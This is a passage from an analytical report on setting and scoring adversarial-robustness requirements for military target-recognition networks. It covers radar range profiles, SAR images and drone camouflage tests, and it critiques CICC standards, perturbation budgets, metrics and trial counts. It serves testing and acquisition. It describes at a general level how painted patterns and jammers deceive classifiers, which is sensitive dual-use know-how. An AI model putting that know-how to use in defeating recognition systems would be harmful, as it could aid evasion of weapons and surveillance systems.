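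The scale also has to be clear. An L2 limit means little without a picture size, because an L-infinity limit of eight levels allows an L2 norm of up to 800 in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels and up to 8,000 in one of 1,000 by 1,000. Units matter too. The 2021 survey used an L-infinity limit of 16 in an experiment on ships and an attack strength of 0.3 in one on ground vehicles, but it doesn't make the unit of the second figure clear. If pixel values in the vehicle experiment ran from 0 to 1, then 0.3 is 30 per cent of the range, almost five times as much as 16 levels out of 255. Yet the survey reports that people couldn't tell the attacked vehicle pictures from the originals, which hardly fits a change that large.

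Even a clear limit doesn't fix how severe a test is. In the ship experiment, the researchers used 420 SAR pictures of container ships, cargo ships, fishing boats and tankers, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They attacked the network in several ways, two of which had the same L-infinity limit of 16:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out the harmful direction for each pixel once and takes one full-sized step. The network still classified 62.79 per cent of the pictures correctly.
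- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the direction after each one and keeps the total change within the limit. The network classified only 29.07 per cent correctly.

With about 84 test pictures, each one changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point, so these figures are rough. The gap of almost 34 points is still too large for the small sample to explain. A buyer who specified "an L-infinity limit of 16" and a minimum accuracy of 60 per cent would have accepted this network after the FGSM test and rejected it after the PGD test. The requirement therefore has to name the attack, or at least a minimum attack strength, as well as the limit.

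### Limits for radar signals

Radar engineers are more used to comparing power than pixel values. They express the ratio between the power of a perturbation, $P_\delta$, and the power of the signal, $P_x$, in decibels (dB):

$$10\log_{10}\frac{P_\delta}{P_x} = -20\ \text{dB} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{P_\delta}{P_x} = 10^{-2} = \frac{1}{100}$$

A perturbation at −20 dB thus has one hundredth of the signal's power and, because power grows with the square of amplitude, one tenth of its amplitude. Someone drafting a contract can easily confuse the two. "One per cent of the signal" means −20 dB if it refers to power and −40 dB if it refers to amplitude, and a perturbation at −40 dB has one hundredth of the power of one at −20 dB.

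A power limit is an L2 limit in another form, so it also lets the attacker choose how to distribute the perturbation. For example, a range profile, the one-dimensional radar signature from the previous section, might have 200 range cells with an average power of 1 in each. At −20 dB the attacker may add a total power of 2. He can spread it evenly, adding a hundredth of the average power to every cell, or put it all in one cell, where it is twice the average and enough to look like an extra reflecting part of the target.

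Gao and colleagues sorted attacks on range profiles in this way, into those that alter every range cell and those that alter selected cells. They found only four studies. Three altered every cell, and the reviewers judged that these attacks would be hard to turn into real signals. The fourth altered selected cells and limited the changes to what a deception jammer, which sends a radar false echoes, could add. A tester who sets only a total power limit treats both kinds alike.

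The ratio of jamming to echo also changes with distance, even when the jammer stays the same. An echo travels to the target and back, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance, while the signal from a jammer on the target travels one way and falls only with the square. If the distance doubles, the echo becomes sixteen times weaker and the jamming four times weaker. A jammer that produces a ratio of −20 dB at one distance therefore produces about −14 dB at twice that distance, before any processing in the receiver. A limit in decibels should come with the distance and the point in the receiver at which it applies.

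### The attack tests in the CICC standard

Clause 11 of CICC's reliability standard lists 18 kinds of test, six of which involve a deliberate attacker. The standard introduces the tests with "may use", so none is compulsory. The table shows what each test measures and whether the standard limits the attack.

| Test | What the attacker works with | What the tester measures | Budget in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
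| Adversarial samples (11.2) | Standard attacks, with changes in brightness, viewing angle or occlusion added | Accuracy under attack, changes in false alarms and misses, average over several attacks | Asks for the threat model, norm, size and number of steps; no figures |
| Fast gradient (11.7) | The model's gradients and a single step | Accuracy under attack | Asks for the norm and size; no figures |
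| Transfer (11.8) | A substitute model that does the same task | Share of attacks that carry over, and successes per query | Asks the tester to control the number of queries; no figure, and no norm |
| Boundary (11.9) | Only the label that the model returns | The smallest change that causes an error | Asks for a record of queries and step size; no limit on either |
| Patch (11.10) | A pattern that someone could print or project | Success at different angles, distances and light levels, and in a replay on site | Asks for physical constraints; no area or placement |
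| Sensor deception (11.11) | Signals aimed at the sensors, in simulation or on a closed site | False alarms, misses, position errors and the effect on systems that combine several sensors | Asks for signal parameters such as strength and angle; no limits |

The six tests cover a good range of opponents. In the fast gradient test the attacker has full access to the model, in the transfer test he has to practise on a different model, and in the boundary test he sees only the final label. The patch and sensor tests cover physical attacks. A drafter could match each test to a situation, such as one where the enemy has captured a drone or has only seen it fly.

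None of the tests has a specified numerical limit. CICC's evaluation clause (13.3) lists fixing the attacker's knowledge, the norm, the number of steps and the maximum number of queries, and refers to a "unified" threat model and budget. This would make results comparable within one evaluation, but two contractors could still choose different budgets and publish results that are not comparable with each other.

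The leniency could be considerable. The standard describes the fast gradient test as a quick way to assess the "lower limit" of basic robustness (基础鲁棒下限). Taken literally, this is wrong, because the test gives an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best attack. A single-step attack can miss errors that a better attack would find within the same perturbation limit, as the ship experiment showed.

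CICC's clause on verification (12.3) makes two more useful suggestions. One is to calculate a certified radius around a test input, a distance within which changes provably don't alter the output. This does give a lower limit on robustness. Sun and colleagues warned that the calculation takes a great deal of computation for high-dimensional inputs such as pictures, and that researchers could generally do it only for particular kinds of classifier.

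The other suggestion is to draw a curve of accuracy against the size of the attack. Suppose a tester shows the invented classifier many tank pictures, with scores spread evenly between 50 and 250. An attack of one level per pixel lowers each score by 100 points, which leaves 75 per cent of the pictures correctly labelled. The figure falls to 50 per cent at 1.5 levels, 25 per cent at two levels and zero at 2.5. A contractor who could choose the attack size after seeing the results would report the 75 per cent. The curve shows all of these results, so a reader concerned with a particular opponent can find the figure that applies.

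### An experiment on radar range profiles

Few Chinese experiments are as close to an actual weapons task as the range-profile experiment by Shen and colleagues, introduced in the previous section. They published it in March 2026 in the journal 空天防御 ("Air and Space Defence"), using 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target. Measured data are an advantage because simulated echoes can leave out noise and clutter that a real radar picks up.

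The model was a small convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in its input. The researchers attacked it with FGSM, PGD and a black-box transfer attack, then built a three-stage defence. The first stage is fast adversarial training, a version of adversarial training that saves computing time. In the second, a separate network called a denoising autoencoder is meant to clean each profile before it reaches the classifier. In the third, an anomaly detector checks the result.

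Here is what the abstract reports:

| Measure | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Not given | 9.2% |
| Accuracy without an attack | Not given | 2.1 percentage points lower |
| Accuracy under attack | Not given | Not given |
| Time to classify a profile | Not given | Less than 20% longer |
| Attack budget | Not given | Not given |

The defence's drawbacks look modest. A radar that has to classify aircraft quickly can probably tolerate a delay of under 20 per cent, and a 2.1-point loss of accuracy may be acceptable if the original accuracy was high. The benefit is much harder to judge without knowing how often the attacks succeeded before the defence was added. An attack success rate of 9.2 per cent would be impressive if the earlier rate was 90 per cent, but less so if it was 20 per cent.

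The missing perturbation budget matters even more. A defence that holds the success rate to 9.2 per cent against perturbations at −10 dB has withstood a hundred times as much power as one that does so at −30 dB. The abstract also doesn't state whether 9.2 per cent is the result for the strongest of the three attacks or their average. Nor does it state whether the white-box attacker knew about the autoencoder and the detector or only the classifier. An attacker who knows the full defence can try to get past all three stages, so a requirement should specify that "white-box" means knowledge of all three.

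If the anomaly detector flags an attacked profile, the researchers may well have counted the attack as a failure, because the model didn't give a confident wrong answer. But an air-defence unit might think the attack had succeeded, since the enemy may only have wanted to keep its aircraft from being identified.

The experiment does show how quickly the field has moved. In 2023 Gao and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proposed a defence for range-profile recognition, and suggested borrowing methods from speech recognition, which also deals with one-dimensional signals. Soon afterwards, *A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* proposed a form of adversarial training for such profiles, and Shen and colleagues have now combined adversarial training with two other defences.

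### A common budget or a plausible opponent

A buyer can adopt an attack and limit that many researchers already use, such as PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or work out what a particular opponent could do and set the limits to match.

The common budget lets a buyer compare modules from two contractors, check whether an update has made a module worse and compare the result with published research. Another laboratory can repeat the test, since the attack software is public and the limit is a single number. Contractors can't easily claim that the tester invented an unfair attack. Sun and colleagues wrote that researchers generally regard PGD as an effective benchmark for defences against white-box attacks, so a contract can cite it as an established test.

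The common budget doesn't describe any real attacker. It became popular because it is easy to calculate with and produces changes that people hardly notice. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at a PLA unit, argued in *An Active Jammer-based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that attacks which exist only in the image can't be carried out physically. *Robustness assessment of DL based automatic modulation*, a Beihang University study of networks that recognise how a radio signal is modulated, reports that ordinary attacks often stop working once the signal passes through a randomly varying radio channel, so tests that ignore the channel give an inaccurate picture of robustness. In such cases the common budget can make a model look weaker than it would be in use.

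A small norm limit can also make a model look stronger, because it leaves out things that opponents already do. In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University studied a jammer that records pieces of the radar's pulse and sends them back. They called this a mainstream form of jamming and wrote that it often distorts range profiles severely. Such distortion may lie far outside a small norm limit, so a radar could pass a test with tiny calculated changes and still fail against a jammer that the enemy has owned for years. Whether such jamming is an adversarial attack is partly a matter of definition, but a radar's failure against it counts either way.

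Some recent work tries to set limits closer to what is physically possible. *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* confines the changes to the target area and keeps their strength within the radar's dynamic range, the span between the weakest and strongest signals it can record. Within those limits, attacks on ten classification models succeeded 35.81 per cent of the time on average. That figure is a better guide to what an opponent might achieve than a success rate under an arbitrary pixel limit, though the researchers checked physical feasibility only by simulating the radar echo.

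*联合误导性与逼真度优化的SAR ATR最优对抗样本生成方法* instead looks for the size of change that best balances misleading the model against keeping the image realistic. Its best values lie between 0.0310 and 0.0369 for six defence strategies. If these are shares of the pixel range, they are close to the familiar 8/255 (about 0.0314). The method makes sense where an intelligence analyst also looks at the image and might notice something odd. No analyst checks the images a missile seeker uses, so an enemy attacking it has no reason to keep them realistic.

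A budget based on a plausible opponent avoids many of these problems, but testers may not have the information to set it. Estimates of an enemy's jammers or camouflage are uncertain, usually secret and liable to change. If the budget is secret too, outsiders can't check it, and a contractor without access to it can't prepare properly. Results from tests based on different opponents can't be compared. A programme office that wants its weapon to pass also has a reason to assume a weak enemy.

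Testing at several levels reduces the dependence on any one estimate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *MFA-Net* with a network that recognises targets for anti-ship missiles from radar, infrared and electronic-support data (intercepted emissions from the target). They trained the network with attacked examples and then examined its performance as interference increased. They reported an overall effectiveness index of 0.8531, which combines recognition quality, resistance to interference and speed, but a qualification official would learn more from the results at each level of interference.

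Equipment should pass or fail qualification on the opponent-based budget, because the test is meant to show whether the equipment will work against an enemy, and results under a common budget don't show that. It is still worth testing under the common budget as well and reporting the result without a pass mark, because this takes little effort and allows different modules and versions to be compared. A very poor result would also give testers a reason to look harder for attacks that an enemy could carry out.

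For the hypothetical drone, the test master plan might specify patterns that cover 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of a vehicle's visible surface, and apply the pass mark at 20 per cent. It would also include a measurement of the drone's accuracy under PGD at 8/255, for the record. The official test institution, with help from intelligence staff, would choose the 20 per cent level and write down why. If intelligence staff later learned that the enemy was covering a third of each vehicle, the institution would already have results at 30 and 40 per cent to use while it prepared a new test.

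## Scoring robustness and setting a pass mark

After the official test institution shows the painted vehicles to the hypothetical drone, it has a list of hits and misses for each pattern. Someone then has to turn the list into a score, set the lowest passing score and decide how many vehicles the test needs for the score to be reliable. The same module can pass or fail depending on these choices.

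### One result, several scores

Suppose a recognition module gets 950 of 1,000 test inputs right before an attack and 700 right under attack, and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the module gets right under attack, here 70 per cent. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error. Researchers usually count only the inputs that the module got right before the attack, because an attack can't cause an error where the answer was already wrong. The rate is therefore 250 out of 950, or 26.3 per cent.

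| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |
| Robust accuracy | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Loss of accuracy | 95% − 70% | 25 percentage points |
| Attack success rate | 250 / 950 | 26.3% |
| Error rate under attack | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |

A contractor would probably rather advertise 26.3 per cent than 30 per cent, though both figures describe the same test. The names of the scores can also mislead. In their 2022 review from NUDT, Li and colleagues call the error rate under attack "adversarial accuracy", a term other researchers use for robust accuracy. Under the NUDT definition, a clause requiring "adversarial accuracy of at least 70 per cent" would accept only modules that the attack defeats at least 70 per cent of the time. A requirement should therefore include the score's formula as well as its name.

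The two main scores are easy to convert if the accuracy before the attack is known:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy before the attack} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Shen and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent for their defended radar model. If they counted only profiles that the model classified correctly before the attack, its robust accuracy would be about 86 per cent if it classified 95 per cent of profiles correctly without an attack, but about 73 per cent if it classified 80 per cent correctly. A buyer requiring robust accuracy of at least 80 per cent would accept the model in the first case and reject it in the second.

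Like a limit on the permitted loss, the attack success rate can favour weak modules. A second module that gets 800 inputs right before the attack and 640 under attack has a rate of only 20 per cent, but it gets 60 fewer inputs right under attack than the first. Robust accuracy is therefore the better basis for a pass mark.

### How large an attack a model withstands

To measure robust accuracy, a tester sets the size of the change and counts the errors. A tester can also look for the smallest change to a single input that causes an error, called the minimal adversarial perturbation. The larger this perturbation is, the more robust the model is on that input.

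For the invented tank classifier, the answer is exact. The absolute values of its weights add up to 100, so the picture with a score of 150 reaches the boundary between "tank" and "truck" at

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{|s|}{\sum_i |w_i|} = \frac{150}{100} = 1.5\ \text{levels}$$

Deep networks have no such shortcut. Li and colleagues explain that finding the exact size of the smallest successful change is NP-complete for these networks, which in practice means that the computing time can become unmanageable as the network grows. Researchers therefore estimate a range. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the smallest successful change can't be larger than one that already works. A mathematical proof gives a lower bound, called the certified radius. If an attack succeeds with a change of four levels and the proof covers changes of up to one level, the smallest successful change is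 between one and four levels.

The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model handles correctly and for which the certified radius is at least as large as the attack budget. For a given budget and set of inputs,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{measured robust accuracy}$$

Suppose the module still handles 700 of 1,000 inputs correctly under attack, and a proof covers 450 of them. Its true robust accuracy on these inputs is between 45 and 70 per cent. It therefore meets a minimum of 40 per cent and fails one of 75 per cent, but the test is inconclusive for a minimum of 60 per cent. The requirement would have to specify what happens in that case. A cautious buyer would demand a stronger attack or a better proof before accepting the module.

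Proofs have become more practical, though mostly for small networks. Li and colleagues describe CROWN, a method that calculates a lower bound for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Its bounds are 26 per cent better than an earlier method's. Networks that search video for vehicles are usually far larger, and a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover a painted pattern. Another score in the review, CLEVER, estimates the lower bound statistically. It doesn't depend on any particular attack, but testers shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

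CICC's reliability standard lists average perturbation among its measures, alongside attack success rate and certified radius, but an average can overstate robustness. If half the inputs fail at a perturbation of one level and the other half at nine, the average is five, yet an attacker limited to two levels can make the system fail on half the inputs. A pass mark should use the share of inputs the system still handles correctly at the agreed perturbation budget.

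### The formulas in CICC's reliability standard

Clause 7.3.4 of the standard (T/CICC 35012-2025) has four formulas for robustness. In the first, $M$ is the number of test samples, $y_i$ the true label of sample $i$, and $\hat y_i^{(*)}$ the model's prediction for it under one fixed disturbance. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{RobustAcc} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(*)} = y_i\}$$

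The second averages this score over $J$ disturbances:

$$\overline{\text{RobustAcc}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\text{RobustAcc}_j$$

The third is the all-pass rate (全部通过率), the share of samples that the model gets right under every disturbance. CICC prints the same symbol for each disturbance, but the explanation below the formula makes clear that it means the prediction under disturbance $j$:

$$\text{PassAll} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(j)} = y_i\}$$

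The fourth measures the loss of accuracy, using the average from the second formula:

$$\text{Drop} = \text{Accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \overline{\text{RobustAcc}}$$

The clause sets no threshold for these scores. It also defines a disturbance as "some kind of damage" or "some kind of attack" (某种损坏或某种攻击), which leaves the same loophole as the standard's definition of robustness, so a contract that uses these formulas has to name the attacks.

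To see how far the scores can differ, suppose the module that gets 950 of 1,000 inputs right is tested against three painted patterns. It gets 700 right under pattern A, 800 under B and 900 under C. The average robust accuracy is 80 per cent, and the drop from 95 per cent is 15 points.

The all-pass rate depends on how much the patterns' errors overlap. The 50 inputs that the module got wrong from the start fail in any case. Pattern A causes 250 new errors, B causes 150 and C causes 50. If all the errors from B and C fall on inputs where A also causes errors, 700 inputs pass under every pattern, or 70 per cent. If the three patterns cause errors on entirely different inputs, 500 pass, or 50 per cent.

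Each figure corresponds to a different enemy. The module averages 80 per cent against one who picks a pattern at random for each vehicle. It scores 70 per cent against one who has tried all three patterns and paints his whole fleet with the most effective one. If he also knows which pattern works best on each vehicle and in each setting, he can push the score down to the all-pass rate. A competent opponent probably falls between the last two, so the average overstates how well the module would perform against him.

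The average is also easy to inflate. If the contractor adds two weak patterns under which the module gets 940 inputs right, the average rises from 80 to 85.6 per cent, though the module is no harder to deceive. The all-pass rate cannot rise when testers add an attack. A drafter should set the minimum for the worst single attack, as the illustrative clause for the drone does, instead of for the average that CICC suggests for acceptance, and should report the all-pass rate next to it.

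### More than thirty metrics

The NUDT review is the most useful Chinese guide to what else a tester could measure. Two of its authors list test and evaluation (试验鉴定, the term in the title of the 2022 military regulations) among their research interests, and one of them also lists defence acquisition. But the review's examples are mobile phones, surveillance cameras and a Tesla, and it proposes no pass mark for equipment.

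Li and colleagues collected 35 metrics and rated each from one to four stars for its relevance to adversarial robustness.

| Stars | What the rating means | Examples | Number of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't measure adversarial robustness, but helps to show that a test is valid | Accuracy before the attack; share of neurons that the test activates | 7 |
| 2 | Relates mainly to other disturbances or to the attack itself | Resistance to blur, image compression and natural noise | 6 |
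| 3 | Relevant, but too narrow to use alone | Accuracy under attack; error rate under attack | 8 |
| 4 | A good indication of adversarial robustness | Size of the change; number of queries; curves of accuracy against attack size | 14 |

The ratings suit research better than qualification. Accuracy under attack gets three stars, while the model's average confidence in the correct class gets four. But the formula for average confidence counts only the attacked inputs that the model classified correctly. If an attack fools a model on 999 of 1,000 inputs and the model is 99 per cent sure of the remaining one, the model scores 0.99. A commander needs to know how many vehicles the drone will miss, which accuracy under attack measures far more directly.

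The four-star rating for the curves is justified. The review describes one that plots accuracy against the number of queries the attacker makes. In the example, two models both fall to zero accuracy by 20,000 queries, but one loses accuracy more slowly. That difference matters if the attacker can make only a few hundred attempts. Another method tries many attack settings at each size of change to the input and keeps only the lowest accuracy. The resulting worst-case curve prevents a contractor from reporting results for badly chosen settings.

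A third method uses the area under the curve as the score. This is convenient for ranking models but risky for accepting them. Measured over four brightness levels, a module that keeps 80 per cent accuracy for the first two and then drops to zero has the same area as one that stays at 40 per cent throughout. If the enemy can reach only the second level, the first module is twice as accurate.

Li and colleagues also recommend that, for a fair evaluation, testers vary the settings of an attack instead of relying on its defaults. Testers should also always report accuracy without an attack, because a defence that ruins ordinary performance is unacceptable. They write that an evaluation should in theory examine the worst outcome, but that in practice people often use averages, and that the choice should depend on the evaluation's purpose. For weapons, the worst outcome is the better measure,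 since the enemy will look for it.

They conclude that no fair and unified metric exists yet, and call for a metric or set of metrics that is general, quantifiable and comprehensive. *A comprehensive evaluation framework for deep model robustness*, by researchers at Beihang University, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and other organisations, similarly argues that evaluations usually rely on simple metrics, which reveal little about the limits of defences.

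One response is to stop measuring robustness through attacks. In *基于决策边界光滑度的深度学习模型对抗鲁棒性评估指标*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), at Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, argued that attack-based scores depend on the attack and the size of the change to the input, and so don't capture the nature of the model itself. They proposed a metric called DBSE, based on the smoothness of the boundary between a model's classes. It finds inputs close to the boundary, extracts their spatial structure and uses entropy to measure how evenly that structure is distributed. They reported that DBSE did better than six other metrics, including attack success rate and smallest perturbation, and took 55 per cent less time than a metric that measures distance to the boundary.

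Such a metric appeals to a buyer because the test contains no particular attacks that a contractor could train a module to resist. But an entropy value has no obvious military meaning. Nobody can say whether a module with a given value would find 80 per cent of painted trucks, so the value is hard to justify as a pass mark. The metric could still help testers choose which of several modules to examine more closely.

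Another approach is to check whether a set of metrics leaves anything out. Shi and Han published *Metric system and its completeness of adversarial robustness evaluation* in the Chinese *Journal of Software* in 2025. *中文对抗攻击下的 ChatGPT 鲁棒性评估* (Zhang et al., 2025) cites it in evaluating ChatGPT's robustness to manipulated Chinese text. For a buyer, a set of metrics is incomplete if two modules can have identical scores and still differ in a way that matters in combat. Robust accuracy alone is therefore incomplete. Of two modules that score 70 per cent, one might miss three in ten of every type of vehicle, while the other finds every tank and misses every missile launcher. A requirement can address this by setting a minimum score for each type.

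The method that Yang and colleagues proposed for target classification in air combat also assesses a classifier's data and platform. Those assessments would help a buyer better understand why a classifier might fail, but strong results for data and platform shouldn't make up for an algorithm that an opponent can easily deceive.

### A grade for testability

CICC's testability standard (T/CICC 35019-2025), in force since 20 November 2025, grades systems from A to E on how well they can be tested. CICC defines this as the degree to which someone can test a system effectively, sufficiently and repeatably with given resources. The grade does not measure quality, so a module that is easy to test could earn an A even if it fails every test.

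The grade comes from a weighted index of nine dimensions: observability, controllability, decomposability, isolability, reproducibility, diagnosability, coverage, automation and data testability. Each has one or more indicators. Evaluators first convert every indicator to a value $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, then calculate a score $S_i$ for each dimension and the testability index $TI$:

$$S_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_{ij} \qquad\qquad TI = \sum_{i=1}^{9} W_i\,S_i$$

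The weights $w_{ij}$ within each dimension add up to 1, as do the weights $W_i$ of the nine dimensions. Experts choose both sets of weights for each kind of system.

| Grade | Index | CICC's description, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90–1.00 | High; covers all key scenarios and fault types |
| B | 0.80–0.90 | Fairly high; covers the great majority of scenarios and fault types |
| C | 0.70–0.80 | Meets basic requirements, with gaps in some dimensions |
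| D | 0.60–0.70 | Rather low; testers can't effectively verify some key risks |
| E | Below 0.60 | Seriously inadequate; can't meet the standard's requirements |

Adversarial attacks enter the index through attack-strategy coverage, one of the four coverage indicators. This indicator is the number of attack methods that testers carried out divided by the number they had planned. The other three are the share of samples from the smallest group, the share of neurons the test activates, and the share of key scenarios it covers.

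Suppose the experts give all nine dimensions equal weight, and all indicators within a dimension equal weight. Attack-strategy coverage then has a weight of 1/9 × 1/4, or 1/36. If testers carry out none of the planned attacks and the system gets full marks for everything else,

$$TI = 1 - \frac{1}{36} = \frac{35}{36} \approx 0.972$$

The system gets an A without facing a single attack. If it scores zero on all four coverage indicators, the index is still 8/9, or 0.889, which is a B. According to the table, a B means that the tests cover the great majority of scenarios.

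Experts can choose unequal weights, and for a weapon they should. If a system scores zero on attack-strategy coverage and full marks on every other indicator, it falls below an A only if coverage has a weight above 0.10, about 3.6 times its equal share. It falls to an E only if the weight exceeds 0.40, which leaves less than 0.60 for all the other indicators. Few experts would accept that, so in practice a weighted index can't make a single indicator decisive.

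The indicator is also easy to satisfy. A tester who plans one weak attack and carries it out scores 100 per cent, while one who plans 20 attacks and completes 15 scores 75 per cent. The results of the attacks do not affect the indicator.

Converting the indicators to a common scale causes another problem. Some conversion is necessary, because the indicators include times as well as shares. For an indicator where more is better, CICC uses

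$$x' = \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

but doesn't define the minimum and maximum. If they are fixed limits such as 0 and 100 per cent, coverage of 90 per cent becomes 0.90. If they are the lowest and highest values among the systems under comparison, two modules with coverage of 90 and 95 per cent get 0 and 1. The same module could then receive a different grade depending on its competitors.

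Evaluators should also check the individual indicators. The "probability of test data contamination" measures how often the system successfully kept production data out of the tests, so a perfect system has a contamination probability of 100 per cent. If evaluators follow the name and treat lower values as better, the perfect system gets a zero for this indicator. With equal weights, that removes 1/27 of the index, more than skipping every attack would.

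The parts of the standard that are more useful for a robustness test are outside the index. For adversarial testing, CICC wants testers to record the strength and success rate of attacks by level and to keep the samples and configuration so that others can repeat the test. For compressed models, it wants a comparison of robustness before and after compression and a limit on how far key measures may fall, though the standard gives no figure for that limit. These requirements would suit the drone, whose processor may need a pruned version of the network.

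### A separate minimum for each criterion

Any weighted index, like an averaged reliability figure, can hide weak results behind strong ones. Suppose a buyer gives ordinary detection a weight of 0.85 and detection under attack a weight of 0.15, and accepts modules with an index of at least 90 per cent. A module that detects every target in ordinary conditions would pass even if it detected only a third of targets under attack.

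| | Ordinary detection | Detection under attack | Weighted index | Result with the index | Result with separate minimums of 90% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module P | 99% | 50% | 91.7% | Pass | Fail |
| Module Q | 91% | 82% | 89.7% | Fail | Pass |

Under the index, a module that misses half the painted vehicles passes, while one that meets both needs fails. Separate minimums avoid this and are easier to explain to a contractor, who can see which figure the module failed to meet.

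Minimums do have drawbacks. A module that finds 99 per cent of vehicles normally and 79 per cent under attack fails an 80 per cent minimum by one point, though a unit might well prefer it to Module Q. Every extra minimum also gives a good module another chance to fail through bad luck. There should therefore be few minimums, and each should protect something the unit can't do without. An index can still help a buyer choose between modules that have met them all.

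The minimums themselves should come from the mission. Suppose a unit needs a 95 per cent chance of finding a painted vehicle and can fly over it twice. If each flight finds the vehicle with probability $r$ and the two results are independent, the unit needs

$$1 - (1-r)^2 \ge 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \ge 0.776$$

A minimum of 80 per cent would be enough unless the pattern that deceives the module on the first flight will also deceive it on the second. In that case, the second flight adds nothing and the minimum has to be 95 per cent. Testers can find out which case is closer to the truth by flying over the same painted vehicles twice.

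CICC's reliability standard offers another starting point. It suggests choosing thresholds with a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to each kind of error, and comparing robustness with the cost of the risk. For weapons, a missed launcher and a strike on a bus have very different consequences, so this method would probably set a stricter limit for false targets than for missed ones. But someone has to put a value on each error, and small changes in those values can move the threshold a long way.

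### How many trials a pass needs

A score from a test is an estimate, and a small test can flatter a poor module. Suppose a system succeeds in each independent trial with probability $p$. The chance that it succeeds $n$ times in a row is $p^n$. A system with a true success rate of 90 per cent gets through 29 trials without a failure only 4.7 per cent of the time, because $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. If a system does so, the tester can therefore claim a success rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, after $n$ successes and no failures, the lower bound at this confidence is

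$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

To support 95 per cent success, the system needs 59 trials without a failure. To support 99 per cent, it needs 299. The requirement can also allow a few failures in exchange for more trials:

| Success rate to support, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 trials | 22 trials | 30 trials |
| 90% | 29 trials | 46 trials | 61 trials |

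Tests with real weapons rarely reach such numbers. If a hypothetical missile programme raised its number of tests against moving targets from eight to 15, and all the shots succeeded, the lower bound would rise from about 69 to about 82 per cent. That gain is useful but too small to support a requirement of 90 per cent. One miss in the 15 shots would reduce the bound to about 72 per cent, only slightly above the bound for eight straight successes.

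Only shots in which someone tries to deceive the missile's seeker count as trials of adversarial robustness. If five of the 15 targets carried a deceptive pattern or decoy and the missile hit all five, the lower bound on its success rate against such targets would be about 55 per cent.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true success rate of 95 per cent, above a 90 per cent requirement, has only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure. Unless the programme pays for more trials, protecting the buyer against accepting a bad system increases the contractor's risk of having a good one rejected.

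The drone's requirement that the module find "at least 80 per cent" of painted vehicles, for example, can be read in more than one way. If the institution shows 100 vehicles per pattern, one reading is that the module passes if it finds 80 of them. On a stricter reading, the result has to support a true rate of at least 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which takes at least 87 vehicles. The table shows how often modules of different quality would pass.

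| True detection rate under attack | Chance of passing if 80 of 100 is enough | Chance of passing if the module must find 87 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 56% | 5% |
| 85% | 93% | 35% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 88% |

The first rule accepts roughly one in seven modules that are five points too weak. The second rule almost never accepts such modules, but it rejects about two-thirds of those that are five points better than required. Under the second rule, a contractor has to aim for about 90 per cent. The choice between the rules is a policy decision, and the test master plan should record it before anyone sees a result.

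Adding patterns to make a test more realistic also makes it stricter. If the module has to find at least 87 of 100 vehicles for each of five patterns, and its true rate is 90 per cent for all of them, it passes all five tests only about 52 per cent of the time, assuming the results are independent. Testers can compensate by showing more vehicles per pattern, which reduces the effect of luck.

### When trials are not independent

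All these calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Independence means that a tester who knows the success rate can't predict the result of the next trial any better by knowing the result of the last one. Tests of recognition software easily violate this assumption.

A drone that flies past a painted truck may record hundreds of video frames. If the pattern deceives the module in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, because the truck, the light and the angle have hardly changed. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials. With $n$ frames in total, $m$ frames per flight and a correlation of $\rho$ between results from the same flight,

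$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a tester has 100 frames, 20 from each of five flights, and the correlation between frames from the same flight is 0.5. The 100 frames carry about as much information as 9.5 independent trials. If the module finds the truck in every frame, a tester who treats the frames as independent will claim a success rate of at least 97 per cent. With 9.5 trials, the bound is roughly 73 per cent. The calculation is only approximate for so few flights, but the error from ignoring the correlation is far larger.

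Repeating a digital test on the same picture adds no information either. Most recognition networks always give the same output for the same input, so a thousand runs count as one trial. An attacker's many attempts to deceive the module on one vehicle also count as one trial, which the module passes only if it withstands them all.

Fifteen missile shots on the same range, in good weather and against the same type of target, show little about how the missile would perform in other conditions. If engineers correct the seeker's software after the eighth shot, the first eight results come from an earlier version of the missile, and combining them with the next seven is hard to justify. Seven successes alone give a lower bound of about 65 per cent on the success rate, which is below the bound the programme had after eight.

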